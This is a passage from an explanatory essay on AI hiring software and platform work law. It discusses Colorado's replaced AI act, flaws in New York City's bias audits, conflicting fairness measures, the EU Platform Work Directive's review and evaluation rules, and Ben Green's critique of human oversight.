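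Colorado repealed the disputed duties on 14 May, before the court had ruled on them. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) concludes that the repeal made many of xAI's claims moot, so we don't know whether the duty of care would have survived. A law that only required employers to publish selection rates might be easier to defend against the argument about speech, because employers would be reporting facts about past decisions and the law would not prescribe a result.

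The replacement keeps notice and human review but drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Discrimination remains illegal under other state laws, and the new act divides liability between developers and deployers according to fault. It also voids contracts that shift liability for a company's own discrimination to others. Developers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations and risks, but a developer that never compared men's scores with women's has no known risk to report. Colorado will thus give people a right to human review but require no audit, the reverse of New York City's arrangement.

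### For and against compulsory audits

The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa made the main scholarly case for compulsory audits in *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (2021). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Employers have a duty not to discriminate, including through rules with a disparate impact.
2. Rejected applicants can seldom prove disparate impact, because employers and vendors hold the evidence and can claim that their software is a trade secret.
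3. A duty that nobody can enforce protects people only if those who owe it check their own conduct.
4. The law should therefore require employers to audit their hiring systems, both internally and through outsiders, and to keep records of applications.

Ajunwa compares this with workplace safety inspections and the financial audits that American law requires of listed companies. Employers that passed an outside audit could display a certification mark. The New York Civil Liberties Union also supports compulsory testing, but has criticised Local Law 144 for covering only race, ethnicity and sex. A New York City employer can therefore comply fully without testing whether its software is biased against disabled or older applicants.

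The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, warned in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) against making audits the main safeguard. It argued that audits tend to measure narrow technical properties, can strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain, and draw attention away from whether anyone should use a system at all. For example, an auditor can find equal selection rates without asking whether the score predicts anything about the job. This is an objection to relying on audits and does not address Ajunwa's second premise.

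New York's published audits give some evidence of how serious these weaknesses are. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits, from 44 reports that employers or vendors had posted by early November 2024, and found that 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues examined 13 reports and found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. These findings are compatible because each audit reports ratios for many groups. If 4% of ratios are low and the ratios are independent, an audit with 20 of them has about a 56% chance (1 − 0.96²⁰) of including at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will be due to chance in small samples, so a single one is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish discrimination.

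**Missing data.** In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose an audit counts 100 men and 100 women, and the software selected 50 of the men and 40 of the women, a ratio of 0.8. If the employer left out 20 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women whom the software rejected, the women's true selection rate is 40 out of 120 and the ratio is 0.67. If the software selected all 20, the ratio is 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that, in the worst case for each group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

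The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids figures like the one based on 17 people, but it also means audits often give no ratio for Native Hawaiian or Native American applicants. Combining data from several employers would help, and the city allows it, but an employer can then post an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appear to have posted results from the same underlying analyses.

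**Auditors paid by the audited company.** The city bars auditors who helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the audited company can still choose and pay its auditor. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Perhaps its clients did not publish the audits they failed. Some audits used invented applicants, and at least one auditor produced the scores with a random-number function. Random scores come out roughly equal for every group, whether or not the software is biased.

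**Conflicting definitions of fairness.** Equal selection rates are only one definition of fairness. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified for a job, and the software selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, regardless of sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 of 50 | 32 of 40 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 of 50 | 12 of 60 |
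| Total selected | 50 | 44 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 73% |

A qualified woman has the same chance of being selected as a qualified man, which is one reasonable definition of fairness. But the impact ratio is 0.88, so selection rates differ, and an employer that interviews the selected candidates will find that a smaller share of the women are qualified. Adjusting the software to equalise one of these figures would disturb another. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that if the share of qualified people differs between two groups, an imperfect predictor cannot have both equal error rates and equal accuracy among those it selects, apart from trivial cases.

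Lawmakers have to decide which figure matters, and New York City chose selection rates. That choice is defensible in hiring because the other figures require knowing which rejected applicants were qualified. Past managers' ratings may also contain the bias the auditor is looking for.

Most of these faults can be fixed. Gerchick and colleagues' recommendations include a central public register of audits, a standard format and tests for more groups. Better audits would still only compare groups, though, and some wrongs do not show up in any such comparison.

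### Wronged at a ratio of 1.0

Suppose the employer repairs its software, and the next year it selects 250 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women, for an impact ratio of 1.0. But when the software imported the applications, it turned two-month career gaps into two-year gaps for 20 men and 20 women, who all lost interviews as a result. Their places went to 20 other men and 20 other women. The auditor compares the totals and finds nothing wrong, although a recruiter who read any of the 40 letters could have spotted the error by checking the CV.

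The employer would get much the same ratio by drawing 500 names at random, because men and women would be selected at nearly equal rates. The best applicant would then have a one in four chance of an interview.

A balanced total can also hide a disadvantage within a group. Say that 400 of the 1,000 women have career gaps and the software rejects them all, while selecting 250 of the other 600. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates is still 1.0, even though the software rejected every woman who took time off to raise children. An auditor would find this only by thinking to compare people with and without gaps.

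The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). About 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones, and argued that its final figures were fair. The Court ruled against the state by five votes to four. It held that the law protects individuals, so promoting some Black employees did not remedy the harm to others whom the test had excluded.

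That ruling helps people who can show discrimination. An applicant whose two-month gap was recorded as two years probably cannot show it if the error affected men and women equally. In New York City she could read on the employer's website that the software had an impact ratio of 1.0, and the employer could lawfully refuse to have anyone look at her file.

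## How review and audits can be joined

An employer that offers reviews and audits its software can use each to make up for what the other misses. Reviewers hear from people who know of a mistake the software made, and an auditor can then check whether it made the same mistake with people who never asked for a review.

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop with officials, companies and researchers, treats challenges to decisions made with US government systems as a way to discover systemic errors. It advises agencies to monitor how many challenges they receive and what these are about, because a high rate may mean that a system needs redesigning or retiring. An employer can do the same if its recruiters record their reason each time they reverse a rejection.

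### One fault and the people it affected

In the year when the software selected 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, 75 rejected applicants asked for a review and 15 succeeded. Counting the successes by sex revealed nothing. Suppose, though, that recruiters had to choose a reason for every reversal:

| Reason for the reversal | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| The software had a fact wrong | 3 | 2 |
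| It counted a career gap too heavily | 1 | 5 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

Six cases about gaps are weak evidence. Even if men and women were equally likely to win on this ground, at least five of the six would be women about one time in nine. But the auditor now has something specific to test, and scores all 2,000 applications again without the deduction for gaps. This time, 60 more women and 10 more men reach the cut-off. The manager who sets the scoring cannot show that gaps are related to how well people do the job, so the employer drops the deduction.

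Until the vendor changes the software, the employer tells recruiters to distrust any score that includes the deduction and to decide those cases afresh. In the European Commission's experiment, people still followed the software after a general warning that it might discriminate. A warning about a specific deduction at least gives recruiters something to act on, and the employer can use planted files to check whether they do.

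That leaves the people the software has already rejected. If the six who won on this ground are among the 70, the employer still has 64 others to find, most of whom never asked for a review. At 20 minutes each, a recruiter can re-examine their files in about 21 hours, whereas rereading every remaining rejection would take 495 hours. If all 64 get an interview, the impact ratio rises to 0.83, from 0.68 after review on request. Some of the jobs will have been filled by then, so the employer may have to offer these applicants the next vacancy.

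Review and audits can be joined only if records are kept. Landau and colleagues recommend that a system be able to reproduce a past decision when somebody challenges it, giving the same output for the same inputs. If the vendor updated the software in March and kept no earlier version, the auditor cannot tell which of January's applicants lost an interview because of the penalty.

Governments have sometimes reviewed past decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency eventually re-examined its fraud findings, and the public learned from this that most of the automated ones were wrong. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. Within days of the A-level results, the government let students have their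 teachers' grades wherever these were higher. This helped every student with a lowered grade without requiring appeals, but it also let some students receive grades that their teachers had set too generously.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which covers drivers, couriers and others who work through apps, provides for both review and periodic evaluation. Under Article 10, a platform must evaluate at least every two years how decisions taken or supported by its automated systems affect workers, including their equal treatment. Workers' representatives take part and receive information about the findings. The article does not prescribe an impact ratio or any other measure, so the findings will depend largely on what a platform chooses to measure.

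The platform must employ enough people to oversee and evaluate the system, and they must have the "competence, training and authority" they need, including authority to override automated decisions. They also have "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment", which most other laws do not provide. Article 11 gives workers a contact person with whom to discuss a decision. It requires that person to have competence, training and authority but does not repeat the protection from reprisal.

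Under Article 11, a platform that suspends an account or refuses payment must give written reasons no later than the day its decision takes effect. The worker or their representative can ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned written reply within two weeks. The article is headed "Human review", but its paragraph on these requests does not specify who must carry out the review. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or pay adequate compensation if it cannot.

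The deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the deadline for replying, because the time for replying runs from the request but the time for correcting runs from "the adoption of the decision". Suppose a platform suspends a driver on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to answer her, but if "the decision" means the suspension, it should have lifted a wrongful suspension by 15 March. National laws could remove the problem by starting the time for correcting when the review ends.

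The directive also requires a platform to act on a fault found in either an evaluation or one worker's review. The platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, if appropriate by changing the system or no longer using it. One driver's complaint can therefore oblige a platform to repair software that affects thousands. But neither of the two articles expressly requires the platform to find other drivers already suspended because of the same fault.

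A Human Rights Watch survey suggests that many workers could be wrongly deactivated. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that nearly a third of the platform workers surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers. In Europe, the directive requires platforms to let workers communicate privately, which gives them a way to find each other, and it allows their representatives to request reviews and support court cases. A union that receives ten similar complaints can therefore do some of the work that the directive does not require of the platform. Platforms that break the rules on evaluation and review face fines up to the GDPR's upper limit, while each country sets its own penalties for breaking the rules on private communication and support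 in court.

### Four countries on time

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had implemented parts of it. Lithuania's parliament voted the day before the deadline, as ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas* reports, and the changes apply from January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*. Estonia's law requires platforms to explain how automated decisions affect workers and gives workers more scope to contest them, according to Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026).

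Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft law to implement the directive. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) note in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, had called on the federal government to produce one before the deadline. A directive generally cannot bind a private company until it is written into national law, so a courier in Berlin still has to rely on the GDPR, which gives companies longer to respond and covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

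On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws, as *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) reports, although the directive expressly gives no grounds for reducing workers' protection.

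### Ben Green's critique

Even a complete set of national laws would not persuade everyone that human oversight protects people. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 insist that officials keep their discretion, and seven require oversight to be "meaningful". Green's argument against all three approaches runs roughly as follows:

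1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them.
3. The condition therefore leaves most of the risk in place while making officials and the public feel safe.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person operating the system, and those who bought or built it escape.

Most of the evidence concerns the second premise. Policies that call for meaningful oversight usually have three requirements. Overseers should be free to override the system, but most officials already are, and Green finds that they tend to override it badly. They should understand how the system works, yet in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. They should also weigh all the other information, but automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions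 to check. Green is no more hopeful about review on request, because people have to ask for it after the harm has happened and the reviewer has the same weaknesses.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the false assurance. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it may never change a sentence, and that if it may, the judge's discretion does not make the score more accurate.

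Green illustrates the shifting of blame with a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false match by facial recognition software. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but they had not chosen the software.

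Green does not want to remove people and let algorithms run by themselves. The proposal is to make institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the system becomes, as Green thinks police facial recognition is. If not, the algorithm's role would depend on how far anyone can trust it and how much individual judgement the decision needs:

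| | Little need for judgement | Much need for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | mostly or only the algorithm | mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

The agency would then have to test the oversight too. Developers would study how ordinary people use the algorithm in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then how the actual staff use it. The agency could introduce the algorithm only if the tests showed that staff could oversee it and made better decisions with it. It would then have to keep monitoring, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group. Finally, the agency would publish its case and wait for public approval. Green models this step on Cambridge,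 Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

The employer's hiring software would probably fail at the first stage. Its makers cannot show that its scores predict who will do the job well, and judging a person's career takes some discretion, so the software belongs in the top right of the table.

### Replies to Green

One reply is that the evidence has become more mixed. Green already acknowledged that child welfare staff in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores. In the later randomised trial, teams of social workers who could see a score seem to have done better than the software would have alone. These findings weaken the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they support Green's demand for testing, because nobody could have known in advance which arrangements would work.

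Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, defend oversight on broader grounds. They accept that overseers may rely too heavily on a system or lack the time and knowledge to question it, but still think an extra safeguard is better than none. Besides catching bias, they say, a human overseer can be held to account and can show empathy, like a teacher who extends a deadline after learning that a failing student is caring for siblings. Green's tests of accuracy would not measure the benefit of empathy. The argument from accountability is more open to objection, because making the overseer liable is close to what happened to the Detroit detective. Corrêa and colleagues find that the AI Act only partly serves these purposes. One reason is that it lacks rules on oversight by the organisation as a whole.

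In the hiring example, human oversight and technical fairness measures plausibly work better together than either does alone. Removing the penalty for gaps corrects a fault that affects many applicants, leaving recruiters to catch individual mistakes that a letter and a CV can expose. But once the software is good, reviewers who check everything can add more errors than they remove, so the combination works best if people concentrate on contested cases and decisions that an audit has marked as doubtful.

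Green's approval stage is harder to apply to a private employer, which doesn't need a city council's approval. As a weaker substitute, the platform directive requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing an automated system or substantially changing it. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay the reasonable costs of the representatives' expert. The representatives can object, but this procedure gives them no veto.

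Joining reviews to audits answers part of Green's critique, because the managers who control the system have to change it in response to what oversight finds. But it could also make false assurance more convincing, since an employer could advertise both its appeals process and its audits while fixing one small fault a year. Landau and colleagues recommend building in an "off-ramp", a way to stop using a system that turns out not to be contestable enough. An employer could go further and decide before launch what error rate would make it switch the software off.

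### Difficulties with the joined design

The people who appeal are a skewed sample of those affected. Suppose 60 people miss out on an interview because of the penalty for gaps and one in ten of them complains, while 300 miss out because of a fault in reading foreign qualifications and one in a hundred complains. The employer will log six complaints about gaps and three about qualifications, although the second fault affects five times as many people. Landau and colleagues note that people on low incomes find it especially hard to contest decisions, because they may be unable to pay a lawyer or take time off for the paperwork. A low rate of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system is working properly, though a high rate is still a reason to investigate.

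The employer can correct for this by having recruiters review some rejections that nobody contested. If a fault caused 70 of 1,500 rejections, a random sample of 100 has about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If it caused 15, the chance is about 64%. A recruiter might fail to recognise the fault, especially without a letter that points it out, so sampling works better alongside appeals than in place of them.

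Sorting reversals by group requires data that people may not want to give and that could bias a reviewer who saw it. An employer can keep answers about sex and ethnicity in a separate file and let only the auditor link them to the log. It should also avoid publishing very small numbers, since a table that shows one reversal for a disabled woman in a small office may identify her. Employers can't always fill in missing answers by guessing, because Article 7 of the platform directive forbids platforms to use their automated systems to infer a worker's ethnic origin or disability. Auditors also need applications to be kept long enough to re-examine, but data protection law generally requires employers to delete what they no longer need. Keeping applications for a fixed period, perhaps a year, would be a reasonable compromise.

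Small employers, by contrast, have too little data. If 5% of rejected applicants asked for a review, an employer that rejects 30 a year would receive one or two requests, too few to show a pattern. Fifty such employers with the same vendor would together receive about 75. If they sent the vendor their reasons for each reversal, without names, the vendor could look for shared faults and warn all of them. In Colorado, where developers must disclose known limitations, a vendor that received these reports would find it harder to claim it didn't know about a fault. Each employer would still have to work out which of its applicants the fault had affected, because employers use different cut-offs.

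Reopening old decisions also costs money, and the cost per correction depends on how precisely the employer can identify those affected. If 20 minutes of a recruiter's time costs €10 and half the files reviewed lead to a changed decision, each correction costs €20. If only one file in fifty does, each correction costs €500. That is cheap for restoring a family's housing benefit but expensive for correcting a rejected application for a summer job. For the summer job, the employer could write to everyone the fault might have affected and review only the files of those who reply, though it would again miss some of the people affected.

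The legal risk may deter employers more than the staff time does. If an employer tells 64 people that an unjustified rule denied them an interview, it gives each of them evidence for a discrimination claim. It would have much less to disclose if it had never kept a log. Lawmakers could require employers to keep the log, and could reduce penalties for those that find a fault, report it and compensate the people it harmed. Competition authorities already reduce penalties for companies that confess to a cartel.
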